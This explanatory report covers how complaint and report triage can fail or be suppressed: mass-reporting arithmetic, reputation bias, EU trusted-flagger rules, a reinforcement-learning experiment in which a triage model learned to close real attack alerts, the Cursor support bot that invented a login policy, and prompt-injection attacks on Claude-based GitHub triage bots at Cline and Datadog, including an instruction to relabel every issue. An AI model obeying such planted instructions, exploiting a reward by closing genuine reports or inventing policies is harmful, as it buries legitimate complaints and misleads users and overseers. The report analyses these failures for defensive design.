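### Why 20 linked accounts count as one source

Suppose 20 accounts each have a score of 0.55, barely better than a coin toss. An account would have this score if the operator had upheld 10 of its 18 past reports. Its odds are 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22 to 1.

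If the post initially seemed equally likely to be harmful or harmless, one report raises the odds that it is harmful to 1.22 to 1. If the reports are independent, the software can multiply the odds by 1.22 for each one. Two reports give about 1.5 to 1, and 20 give about 55 to 1. The system would estimate a 98% probability that the post is harmful, although none of the reporters is much more accurate than chance.

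The arithmetic is correct if 20 people looked at the post separately. If one person controls all 20 accounts, the 19 reports after the first would arrive whether or not the post was harmful, so they add no evidence. The correct odds are still 1.22 to 1, or a probability of 55%.

Starting from lower odds that a post is harmful only raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. If one post in 100 is harmful, the same 20 reports leave the odds at about 0.6 to 1, too low for removal. Reports from 40 accounts raise the odds to about 31 to 1.

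Many real cases fall between full independence and full control. Followers of the same celebrity may each decide for themselves whether to report a post, but only after reading the same angry message about it. Survey statisticians estimate that *n* related answers are worth roughly *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between the related answers. The table applies this formula to the 20 reports.

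| Correlation between reports | Worth this many independent reports | Odds that the post is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 55 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

The odds depend heavily on independence. In this approximation, even a correlation of 0.1 reduces them from 55 to 1 to about 4 to 1. An operator will rarely know the exact correlation, so it is safer to group accounts that often report the same posts at nearly the same time and count each group as one source. If 17 of the 20 accounts belong to one group and the other three are independent, the operator has four sources, and the odds are about 2.2 to 1.

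Grouping coordinated reports can also lead an operator to discard genuine ones. If ten friends all report a post humiliating their classmate, their reports are coordinated but genuine, and an operator that discards coordinated reports will lose all ten. Counting the friends as one source would still leave a report for someone to read. Operators should therefore use grouping to limit what software may remove automatically, not to close reports.

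Scores alone are weak protection because attackers can earn high ones. A single upheld report raises a new account's score to 0.67, or odds of 2 to 1. If the system treats twenty such accounts as independent, their combined odds exceed a million to one. Reports of obvious spam are easy to get right, so they should count little toward a reporter's score on political posts.

Account age doesn't solve this either. Meta found an operation in Pakistan that had mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, probably to store and use later once they had "pre-aged". Meta discusses these accounts under fraud, not mass reporting, but anyone can use an old account to file a report.

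### What scores cost honest reporters

The first drawback affects newcomers. Many people never report anything until something happens to them, such as a stranger posting their private photos, so they have a score of 0.5 when they most need the platform to take their report seriously. Under the formula, a thousand independent newcomers would have no more influence than one.

Giving newcomers more weight has its own danger. The platforms in the Chinese case discounted accounts that often filed reports without a valid reason, which made the campaign harder to run but didn't stop it. The office looked for new accounts, and its staff even welcomed the visiting researchers because their phones came with unused ones.

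An operator can reduce this conflict by using reporters' scores to decide only whether a report can trigger automatic removal, and not whether a person reads it. The stranger's photos would then still reach a moderator, and 50 new accounts could not remove a critic's post by themselves. This requires enough moderators to read the reports, and a campaign could still waste their time.

A second problem is that the operator's own mistakes can lower reporters' scores. Suppose someone files ten genuine reports. If the operator judges them all correctly, the reporter's score is 11/12, or 0.92. If the operator wrongly closes four, the score is 7/12, or 0.58, and the odds assigned to the next report fall from 11:1 to 1.4:1.

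If the system gives less attention to reports from people with low scores, it will wrongly close more of them, which lowers those scores further. People whose reports are hard to judge, such as those who report abuse in a language few moderators know, would suffer most. The operator can interrupt this cycle by leaving out of the score any report that nobody read, that closed when a timer expired, or that a model decided without human review. It can also have a person judge a random sample of reports from low-scoring reporters, and correct a reporter's score after a successful appeal.

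The formula also counts a report as evidence that the post is harmless when the reporter's score is below 0.5. A newcomer whose first report the operator wrongly closes drops to 1/3, or odds of 0.5 to 1, so this person's next report would count in the post's favor. Someone with a collection of discredited accounts could even protect a harmful post by reporting it. The simple fix is to never let a report count in a post's favor.

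People can contest a bad score only if they know about it and have some way to appeal. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, note that people who report posts have few or no ways to appeal a platform's decision, because appeals are mostly for people whose posts it has removed. In their survey experiment with 2,936 people in the United States, participants wanted timely updates on their reports, but also protection against false reports. A platform can offer updates more easily than visible scores. Visible scores would help honest reporters correct mistakes, but would also show attackers which of their accounts the platform still trusted.

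### Reputation and borderline bug reports

Human reviewers may also give more credit to people with a good record. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in 9,942 public reports on HackerOne and found 259 pairs that described the same type of flaw in very similar words but had different outcomes.

The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs (60%). The reporter with the lower reputation did better in 25%, and the two had equal reputations in the remaining 15%. Excluding these ties, the higher-reputation reporter did better in 70% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if reputation made no difference.

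Zheng and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict whether a report was valid. Among the reports it predicted to be invalid, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from reporters with a high reputation, but only 31% of those from reporters with a low one. The difference suggests that reputation matters most when the text doesn't make clear whether a report is valid.

Neither result proves favouritism. Experienced researchers are right more often, so a model that rejects one of their reports is more likely to be mistaken. Even reviewers who never looked at the name would therefore accept more of their rejected reports. Experienced researchers may also attach better evidence, such as a video, which a comparison of texts would miss. Every accepted report also raises a researcher's reputation, so reputation is partly a result of the outcomes.

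Similar words can also describe problems of different severity. In one pair of reports, both researchers said that an outside page could trick visitors into clicking on a hidden copy of a website. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem reported by a researcher with a reputation of 8,342. The Kubernetes software project classed the report from a researcher with a reputation of 44 as "informative" because an attacker couldn't use the flaw to change anything sensitive, so both decisions may have been right.

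If some of the gap is favouritism, operators are losing genuine reports from newcomers even without an attacker. Triage software trained on past decisions may learn the same preference and make the problem worse. An operator can test for favouritism by having a second reviewer judge a sample of borderline reports with the reporters' names hidden. Operators can still use the names to help decide which reports to read first.

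### Trusted flaggers and the EU's misuse rule

Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, national regulators accredit organisations as trusted flaggers for particular kinds of illegal content. The organisations must show expertise, independence from platforms, and care and accuracy in their reports. Platforms must give trusted flaggers' notices priority over those from ordinary users, and regulators can suspend or revoke the status if the notices are often inaccurate.

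A trusted flagger's influence therefore doesn't depend on how many accounts it has or on a score the platform calculates in private. A trusted flagger can also help people who have no standing of their own. In the Instagram case, Meta gave no weight to a friend's report that a video was an AI-generated impersonation. A trusted flagger with the right expertise could have examined the friend's evidence and submitted a notice that Meta had to prioritize, though Meta could still have rejected it.

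Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed eight people from seven of these organisations. The EU had 46 trusted flaggers when the researchers invited them, and regulators accredited ten more soon afterwards. One organisation spent more than 200 hours over six or seven months on its application. The status brought no money, and staff in several organisations fitted the work around other duties.

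Platforms also limited how much trusted flaggers could submit. Meta accepted only 20 web addresses at a time, so one organisation had to split reports it had previously sent in a single email. Another described a platform with a limit of ten and a form that expired after an hour. Such limits slow down reporters whose reliability a regulator has already checked, though they make sense against mass reports from unknown accounts.

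Priority doesn't guarantee the right decision either. When one organisation reported posts as illegal under specific laws, platforms replied that the posts didn't break their terms of service, without saying whether they were illegal. Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed only seven organisations, too few to show how often this happens, and didn't interview any platforms. Most victims also can't rely on the scheme, because fewer than 60 organisations cover the whole EU and each must stay within its own field.

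Accreditation can also concentrate power. Legal scholars cited by Sekwenz and colleagues warn that public authorities acting as trusted flaggers could use platforms to censor on their behalf. The Chinese office had to pose as a crowd of ordinary users, but an accredited authority could make the same request openly and have it reviewed first.

Article 23 of the Act requires a platform to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The platform must judge each case on its own, considering how many of the person's notices were unfounded, what share of the total they made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Considering the share helps people who report often and are usually right. The word "manifestly" protects people who make an honest mistake about a difficult post.

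Kayser-Bril doubted in 2021 that the proposed version would change much, because a platform would treat any report as valid if the sender declared it was made in good faith. The final rule applies to people who "frequently" submit unfounded notices, so if 1,000 people each file one false notice, the platform may not have to suspend anyone. If one person uses 1,000 accounts, the platform has to connect the accounts before it can apply the rule.

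Article 23 also may not cover ordinary reports that a post breaks the platform's own rules, because it concerns notices about illegal content. The teenagers in Kayser-Bril's investigation mostly reported their targets for spam, impersonation or self-harm, which platforms often treat as violations of their own rules. A platform can still punish such false reports under its terms of service, as Meta did in Vietnam, but Article 23 may not require it to.

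A suspension can also block genuine reports, because the platform doesn't process any of the person's notices while it lasts. Someone suspended for sending ten weak notices could be unable to report a real threat. The platform could reduce this risk by continuing to check notices about immediate danger through a separate channel. Article 23 also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. If a platform wrongly upholds a series of false reports, it could suspend the victim under this rule, and the victim would then depend on the Act's right to an appeal not decided by software alone.

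## When the operator, or its AI, is the subject of the complaint

An appeal does little good if the organisation deciding the appeal does not want the complaint. An operator can suppress reports without fake accounts or planted text, because it designs the form, sets the targets for its staff and software, and decides who can speak to a person. Its motive to do so is strongest when the complaint is about the operator itself, as when a customer disputes a bank's charge or reports a fault in a company's app.

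Outsiders usually can't tell from the results whether an operator meant to suppress complaints. A bank that hides its complaint form to avoid paying refunds loses the same complaints as a bank whose form is hard to find because its website is outdated. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a memo comparing the cost of refunds with the likely fines. In many cases, managers probably never planned to suppress complaints, but once they learn that their system rejects genuine ones, they choose to leave it running because repairs cost money.

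### A reward that favours closing reports

A badly chosen target can cause wrongful closures that nobody wants. Canale gives an example from an experiment that trained a small triage model, Qwen3-4B. The model first learned from 1,208 security alerts with known answers, taken from the simulated company in Canale's other tests. Canale then used reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

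The score depended mainly on the verdict, with smaller bonuses and penalties for the evidence that the model cited.

| Model's verdict | If the alert is a real attack | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

Together the numbers favour closing alerts, though each looks reasonable by itself. Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being a real attack. Closing it earns one point if it is a false alarm and loses one if it is an attack, for an average of (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. Sending it for review earns half a point if it is an attack and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* is 0.4, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is lower.

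If each of 100 alerts has a 30% chance of being an attack, closing them all scores about 40 points (70 gained minus 30 lost), while sending them all for review scores 15. A model that maximised its score would close all 100, including about 30 real attacks.

The "malicious" verdict yields the highest reward once the probability exceeds 0.5, so "needs review", the verdict intended for doubtful cases, is the best choice only between 0.4 and 0.5.

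A larger penalty for closing an attack lowers the threshold. If the penalty is *c* points and the other rewards stay the same, closing has a higher expected reward than review only when *p* is below 1 ÷ (*c* + 1.5). A penalty of 5 gives a threshold of about 15%. For review to have the higher expected reward on every alert with more than a 1% chance of being an attack, the penalty would have to be 98.5 points.

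In Canale's simulator, the wrongful closures were known, but a company usually doesn't know which of its closures are wrong. Suppose its complaint staff can only close a complaint or send it for review, and earn the points the table gives for each. The company learns of a wrongful closure only if the customer objects, and only one customer in five does, so the other four closures count as correct. Closing a genuine complaint then earns an average of 0.6 points, compared with 0.5 for sending it for review, so even an employee who was certain that a complaint was genuine would score higher by closing it.

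### What the training runs did

Canale left ten of the 26 attack types out of the model's training, then tested it on 83 alerts from those types to see how it would handle unfamiliar attacks. Six reinforcement learning runs each started from the model after it had been trained on the labelled examples once. For comparison, Canale trained that same model on the examples a second time, without reinforcement learning.

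| Training | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed | Familiar attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the examples | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
| Two passes through the examples | 13% | 2% | 89% |

Reinforcement learning increased wrongful closures in every run. It also removed more false alarms, so an operator that looked only at the last column would have chosen the worse model. The model still closed 71% of the unfamiliar attack alerts when trained with a common safeguard that discourages it from moving far from its starting point.

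Reinforcement learning appeared to help when training covered all 26 types. In the single run of that version, the share of attack alerts it closed fell from 26.9% to 15.6%, while Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 45.2%. An operator that tests a complaint model only on familiar kinds of complaint could therefore see an improvement while the model gets worse at new ones. That would be a serious mistake, because the first few reports of a new fault are often the only warning the operator gets.

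Canale suspects that the model learned the incentive in the reward, and that it estimated unfamiliar attacks were the least likely to be real. The experiment can't test this directly, because the answers don't show the model's estimate of how likely an attack was to be real. Every trained model gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because the labelled examples had always used that number.

A fivefold increase in the penalty for closing an attack alert didn't settle the question. The model closed 43% and 70% of the unfamiliar attack alerts in two runs, compared with 57% and 68% under the original penalty. This may be partly because the training method compares several answers to the same alert and rescales their scores. If every answer is either a closure or a request for review, a closure's rescaled score is equally far below the average whether the penalty is one point or five.

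The model also learned little in each run, since only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers gave it anything to adjust to. The results come from one small model and simulated alerts, and nobody was trying to suppress anything. But the arithmetic applies to any operator that uses similar rewards, even if something else caused Canale's results.

### Meta's estimate of its own failures

According to a 2023 Meta document, safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Reuters described the estimate in November 2025, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

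Another document from that year said Meta hoped to dismiss no more than 75% of valid scam reports. At the same volume, that would still have been 75,000 reports a week. The 96% figure combines reports Meta ignored with reports it judged wrongly, so it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to automated triage.

A recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force told Reuters that someone had taken over her Facebook account and was using it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She reported it repeatedly and asked her friends to do the same, and she estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. The account stayed online for weeks, although organisers of false campaigns have had accounts removed with similar numbers of reports. A former colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four others also lost money before Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment on her case.

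Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view of how the company deals with fraud. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. These figures concern ads, whereas the 96% estimate was about messages, which his quoted comments don't directly address. The fall in user reports may also mean either that people see fewer scams or that they have stopped bothering to report them.

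The documents contain clear evidence of a financial motive for tolerating scam ads. Meta banned advertisers only if its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. In the first half of 2025, according to one document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take measures costing more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the 0.15% figure was a projection, not a hard limit.

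That motive doesn't explain the 96%, because fraudsters don't pay Meta to send messages. Neglect fits the evidence better. A 2022 document acknowledged a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection, and Meta later told safety staff to limit their use of its computers because it was prioritizing virtual reality and AI. But by 2023 managers had an estimate of the damage, and the new target still allowed three of every four valid reports to be wrongly dismissed, so the losses that followed were no longer an oversight, whatever the original cause.

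Better triage would have corrected only some of Meta's mistakes. When Singapore police gave the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest, which included offers of fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Software that applied those rules perfectly would still have rejected about 112 of the 146 examples.

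### Forms that discourage complaints

An operator can also lose complaints before they reach triage. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram lacked a simple way to report illegal content and an effective way to challenge moderation decisions. The Digital Services Act requires both.

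The Commission objected to unnecessary steps in Meta's reporting process and to "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer people away from what they are trying to do. According to an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Commission thought these could be "confusing and dissuading", and Meta denies breaking the law. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the appeals process also did not appear to let users explain why they disagreed. Without an explanation, whoever decides the appeal has little more information than the person or model that made the first decision.

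A second preliminary finding, in April 2026, concerns reports of children under 13, whom Instagram and Facebook don't allow. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) found that people needed up to seven clicks just to open the reporting form, which didn't fill in their information automatically. Even after a report, Meta often failed to follow up properly, and the child could go on using the account without any check. Meta has the right to reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

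Small obstacles to reporting add up. If one person in ten gave up at each of seven clicks, fewer than half would reach the form. A company that measures safety by the number of user reports it receives can therefore appear to halve the problem without removing any harmful posts.

Neither finding shows why Meta designed its forms as it did. Extra questions can help reviewers, and some friction makes flooding harder. These explanations can be tested by asking what each step is for. A fourth menu before the form opens gives the reviewer no information, unlike a question about where the post appeared, and a determined flooder can automate the clicks. Other forms on the site also offer a comparison. The company can evidently make a simple form if buying an advertisement takes two clicks while reporting a child's account takes seven.

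### A chatbot that explains the problem away

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, found that it logged them out whenever they switched computers. When they asked customer support for help, a reply signed "Sam" called this "expected behavior" under a new login policy, according to Fortune. One email, quoted by eWeek, described a limit of "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

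Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI chatbot. The company's co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised and blamed a false answer from the AI and a fault in how Cursor managed login sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which summarises a report in The Register. Some customers had already cancelled their subscriptions.

Nobody at Cursor appears to have wanted this. The chatbot's answer hurt the company as well as its customers, some of whom left over a restriction that didn't exist. But the invented policy was an effective way to suppress a bug report. Like a cover story given to a model, it gave customers a plausible reason to think that nothing was wrong. Customers who believed it had no reason to complain again, and a busy support team would have had no reason to reopen a question that already had an answer.

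People discovered the error because a user posted about it on the forums Hacker News and Reddit. A customer reading one private email couldn't have known that the policy was false, but other customers and Cursor's own staff could check a public post. Complaints about personal matters, such as a disputed medical bill, rarely get that kind of scrutiny.

A company can prevent this error fairly cheaply by keeping a list of its real policies and having ordinary software block any reply that cites a policy not on the list. This wouldn't stop the chatbot from misapplying a real policy, so customers would still need a way to dispute its answers.

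### Complaints about the AI itself

When a customer disputes a chatbot's answer, the same chatbot may handle the dispute. In Cursor's case, a second reply from a model with the same information could easily have repeated the invented policy. Even a model that didn't favour its own answers could have done this, because it would still have lacked the fact it needed.

Favouritism would be a separate problem. A model might judge an answer more leniently because it produced the answer, or because the complaint names the model or its developer. This possibility particularly matters for AI companies, which may use their own models to sort complaints about their own products. Claude models, for example, label and match reports about Claude Code, though this alone doesn't show that they favour the product.

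An operator can test its triage model for favouritism by submitting the same complaint several times, changing only the name of the accused model or company. It can also attribute the same faulty answer to the triage model in one version and to a competitor's model in another. If the verdict changes with the name, the model is biased. If the model wrongly rejects every version, it probably lacks information or has poor instructions, and a different model given the same information and instructions may make the same mistake.

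These tests can miss favouritism that doesn't depend on names, because a model may respond to a familiar writing style. The operator can also compare the model's verdicts with those of people who haven't seen the model's verdicts and don't know which system wrote the disputed answer.

A human reviewer can be biased too. An employee whose team built the chatbot may have as much reason to defend it as the chatbot's maker does. If a complaint alleges serious harm, someone outside that team should be able to read the original text, not only a summary written by the accused system.

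### When giving up counts as success

Companies often judge a support chatbot by "containment", the share of conversations that never reach an employee. In *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, Brinsa (2026) points out that this measure counts a customer who gives up the same as one who closes the chat after getting a good answer.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot. It solves the problem for 600, another 250 give up, and 150 reach an employee. The containment rate, the share of customers who never reach an employee, is 85%. The company then makes the button for reaching an employee harder to find, and 100 of those 150 customers give up too. Containment rises to 95%, although the chatbot has solved no more problems than before. A manager with a containment target would see this as progress without having decided to ignore complaints.

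Pricing can create a similar incentive. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This helps customers in one respect, because a business doesn't pay Zendesk for an attempt that failed. But it also gives Zendesk a reason to keep customers with the AI. Zendesk can do that by improving the AI's answers or by making employees harder to reach, and the fee is the same either way.

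New York City's consumer protection agency cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner in which chatbot users had 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes. Chatbots have improved since then, so the figures may be out of date, but the difference still matters because a billing dispute is usually a complaint that the company itself has done something wrong. Even a chatbot that understands the problem may need permission to return money.

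Consumers in China have reported similar problems. The China Consumers Association said complaints about AI customer service rose markedly in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026), though the article doesn't give the number of complaints. In one case, a faulty smart lock shut a woman and her family, including a six-month-old baby, out of their home. The company's hotline offered only an AI system, and after about 50 minutes she paid for a locksmith herself. A man who had bought the wrong version of a game couldn't reach anyone to process his refund because automated replies kept directing him to other services.

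These cases came to light because both customers knew of another organisation and took the time to complain to it. Neither case shows that the company meant to obstruct the customer. The lock company may have assumed that its AI could handle every call, which would be careless for a product that controls access to people's homes.

Samuel Levine, who heads New York's agency, does allege intent. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies had "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints". Some companies may well do this, but Levine was accusing companies in general. Proof against a particular company would require something like an internal message showing that a manager knew the chatbot was failing and chose to keep customers away from staff.

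### Rules on access to a human

Laws that guarantee access to a person have the advantage of not requiring proof of intent. California already requires food delivery platforms with automated support to let customers connect promptly with a person, according to a California Legislature analysis. A much broader California law, AB 1609, takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York City proposed its own rule on October 20, 2026.

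| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with exemptions | Any doing business in the city whose customer service is wholly or almost wholly automated |
| Access to a person | A good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | A single step, such as pressing 0, or an alternative such as a callback |
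| Required figures | None | Yearly counts, including customers who return within 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000 for an initial violation, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500, plus restitution to customers |

The California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), also directs businesses to try to limit each wait on hold to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer stuck with a chatbot can't sue under it.

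The law's exemptions leave out some of the people who most need help. Credit bureaus are exempt, so a borrower trying to correct an error in a credit file gains no new right to speak to a person. Hospitals are exempt even for billing. The law also excludes services that have a free version, so it probably doesn't help someone when a free social network ignores their abuse report.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609* (2026) sets out the arguments over an earlier draft of the bill. The bill's sponsor, a union of communications workers, said customers got trapped in repetitive loops, and also wanted to protect jobs. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that strict time limits would raise costs and rush employees into mistakes, including some that could compromise customers' data. This concern is reasonable because a fraudster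 trying to take over an account would also want an employee to hurry. Legislators have since softened the requirement to a good-faith effort, and the final law lets a business offer an appointment.

Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* criticised a version of the bill with a five-minute limit. It argued that the state would struggle to prove violations because businesses didn't have to record how long customers waited, and that the law should instead require companies to resolve problems effectively. The final law still doesn't require those records. But a standard based on resolution requires someone to decide whether a complaint was resolved, and if the company decides, it can count an invented policy as a solution.

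New York's proposal addresses the measurement problem more directly. Businesses would have to count the automated interactions they resolved without transferring the customer to a person, and those involving someone who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. If a company claims that its chatbot resolves 90% of complaints but a third of its customers return within three days, an investigator has good reason to question the claim. But as Brinsa notes, the second figure misses anyone who gives up for good. It would also have missed a Cursor user who believed the invented policy and never wrote again.

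The proposal covers bad answers as well as missing staff. If a business promised customer service but repeatedly gave customers irrelevant or wrong information, or kept sending them to menus that didn't address their problem, the city could treat this as a deceptive practice. This is important because a right to speak to a person doesn't help customers who believe a false answer and so don't ask for one.

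If a business offers no specified route to human help, the city would presume that it is breaking the rule unless the business shows otherwise. Another provision would prevent companies from using their reliance on technology as a defence against any violation the agency enforces, so a company in Cursor's position couldn't avoid responsibility by saying that the AI made up the policy.

The rule isn't final. The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19, and Levine said the starting date would depend on how many comments the agency received. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would make businesses nationwide disclose their use of automated systems and offer a transfer to a human on request, according to Contact Center Pipeline.

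Even a quick transfer to a person may achieve little. Brinsa observes that the records New York would require show whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether that person then corrected the charge. California's law defines a customer service agent as a human who provides service or support to customers, and doesn't require that person to have the authority to issue a refund or overrule the chatbot.

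## What the triage agent may do and what humans must approve

The operator of a triage system decides which actions the AI may take by itself and which need a person's approval. These permissions limit the damage from a bad verdict, whether it results from planted text, a cover story or an ordinary mistake. But a complaint that reaches a person can still fail if that person only approves what the AI recommends.

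| What the agent may do | What one bad verdict can do |
|---|---|
| Write a recommendation for staff | Mislead the person who reads it |
| Label or close the report it is reading | Hide that report, possibly before anyone has read it |
| Edit, label or close any report | Hide or alter other people's reports |
| Run commands on a machine that shares files or credentials with other systems | Damage the product itself |

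The third row matters most for suppression. An attacker usually can't add text to someone else's private report. But if the agent can change every report in the system, the attacker can file a new one containing the instruction.

### Cline's triage bot

On December 21, 2025, the developers of the coding tool Cline added a bot that used Anthropic's Claude to triage new issues on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the bot could read the project's code, write to issues, and run commands on the temporary machine where it worked, but it could not change the code. It also shared a store of reusable files with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An outsider who got the bot to run a malicious command could tamper with those files, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal the credentials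 for publishing Cline.

In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan describes finding the weakness in late December and confirming it on a copy of the project. Khan reported it on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email, and tried again on January 8, January 18 and February 7. The only reply was a ticket number. Khan published the findings on February 9, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

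By then, someone had probably already used the weakness. Khan found traces of tampering in nightly jobs that failed between January 31 and February 3. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong credential for npm, the index from which developers install JavaScript packages. On February 17, someone used the npm credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed the AI agent OpenClaw. That version stayed up for about eight hours. OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the release contained no malicious code, but someone with the same access could have published malware like LiteLLM's.

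Neither account proves that the intruder got in through the triage bot. Khan calls it the most obvious route, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the exploitation reportedly happened.

The intruder does not seem to have wanted to suppress any reports. Khan's genuine warning still went unanswered for 39 days with no attacker involved, and Cline later called its response time "unacceptable". The bot's permissions would also have made suppression easy, because permission to write issues on GitHub includes closing, relabelling and editing them. Whoever controlled the bot could have closed other users' reports, including a public warning about the bot itself, though nothing suggests that anyone did.

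### An attempt to relabel every report

Ten days after the Cline release, someone tried to alter other people's reports through a triage bot. The target was Datadog, which makes monitoring software and publishes much of its code on GitHub. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe an account called hackerbot-claw that claimed to be an AI agent. Over four days, it proposed 16 code changes and opened two issues across nine projects.

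Both issues targeted Datadog's triage bot, which also ran Claude. The first contained an instruction to put the attacker's own "reviewed" label on every open issue, and the second an instruction to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the project's code. The model identified both as manipulation and continued its normal triage.

The attacker also asked for a short story about itself, so this looks more like showing off than trying to bury anything. Still, bulk labelling would be effective at suppressing reports in a project where labels start timers, such as the Claude Code tracker.

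Hamsen and colleagues say that even a successful attack could not have reached important secrets, created code changes or added code to the project, but this assurance doesn't cover labels. The model's refusal may have been the only barrier to an attacker relabeling other people's reports, and they don't consider refusals reliable. They cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may resist better, but a project can receive a great many issues, and each could be another attempt.

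### Limits that protect reports as well as secrets

Hamsen and colleagues recommend a design in which the model reads a proposed code change and writes one word to a file. Ordinary software then checks that the word is one of three permitted categories and applies it as a label to that submission. Only this last step has the credential for changing anything on GitHub. The design doesn't depend on the model refusing an attacker's instructions, because an attacker who fully controlled the model could only choose the wrong label for their own submission.

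Cline's documentation now includes a sample workflow with a similar separation. One job checks that the person calling the AI has permission to change the project. A second runs the AI with read-only access, and a third posts the answer as a comment without running the AI. Cline warns that text in an issue could still cause the AI to misuse the second job, which can read an access key and reach the internet. Another drawback for triage is that the AI doesn't analyze an outsider's report until someone on the project asks it to.

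Most published advice on these permissions is about theft and sabotage. Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", under which an AI workflow should have at most two of three capabilities: reading untrusted text, accessing secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. Cline's bot in effect had all three. But a bot that can read and close public issues, with no access to secrets, has only two, so it would comply with the rule and could still close every report in the tracker.

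The same is true of a change GitHub made in June 2026. As GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains, jobs that outsiders can start may now read the project's main store of reusable files but not write to it. This closes the likely route from Cline's triage bot to its release job, but it doesn't stop a bot from closing issues.

An operator that wants to protect reports therefore needs to set its own limits on the agent. Software outside the model can restrict the agent to the report it is handling, so that text in one report never affects another. It can also cap the number of closures per hour, which would stop a bulk attack early. A closing policy, which reduced wrongful closures in Canale's tests, goes further by restricting what the agent may do to the report it is handling. Under the strictest limit, the agent may not close any reports.

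### How Elastic's system works

Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, chose the strictest limit. It received more than 1,390 reports of security flaws through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the Claude-based system the company built in response.

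HackerOne's own AI screens the reports first, and only those it marks for validation enter Elastic's system. The first agent then works through eight stages:

1. Summarise what the researcher claims, including the product, version and type of flaw.
2. Judge whether this is a security problem or the product working as designed.
3. Ask who could realistically exploit it, what access that person already has, and what they would gain.
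4. Check that Elastic still maintains the product and version.
5. Score the severity.
6. Decide whether an automated test is possible.
7. Recommend testing the claim, accepting it as a theoretical flaw, rejecting it, or asking the researcher for more information.
8. Recheck the analysis, for example for signs that it copied the researcher's view of how serious the flaw is.

The second and third stages depend on knowledge that a general model lacks. For example, several Elastic features are designed to fetch data from other addresses, which might be a serious vulnerability in another company's product. Elastic therefore wrote its engineers' knowledge into rules for the agent.

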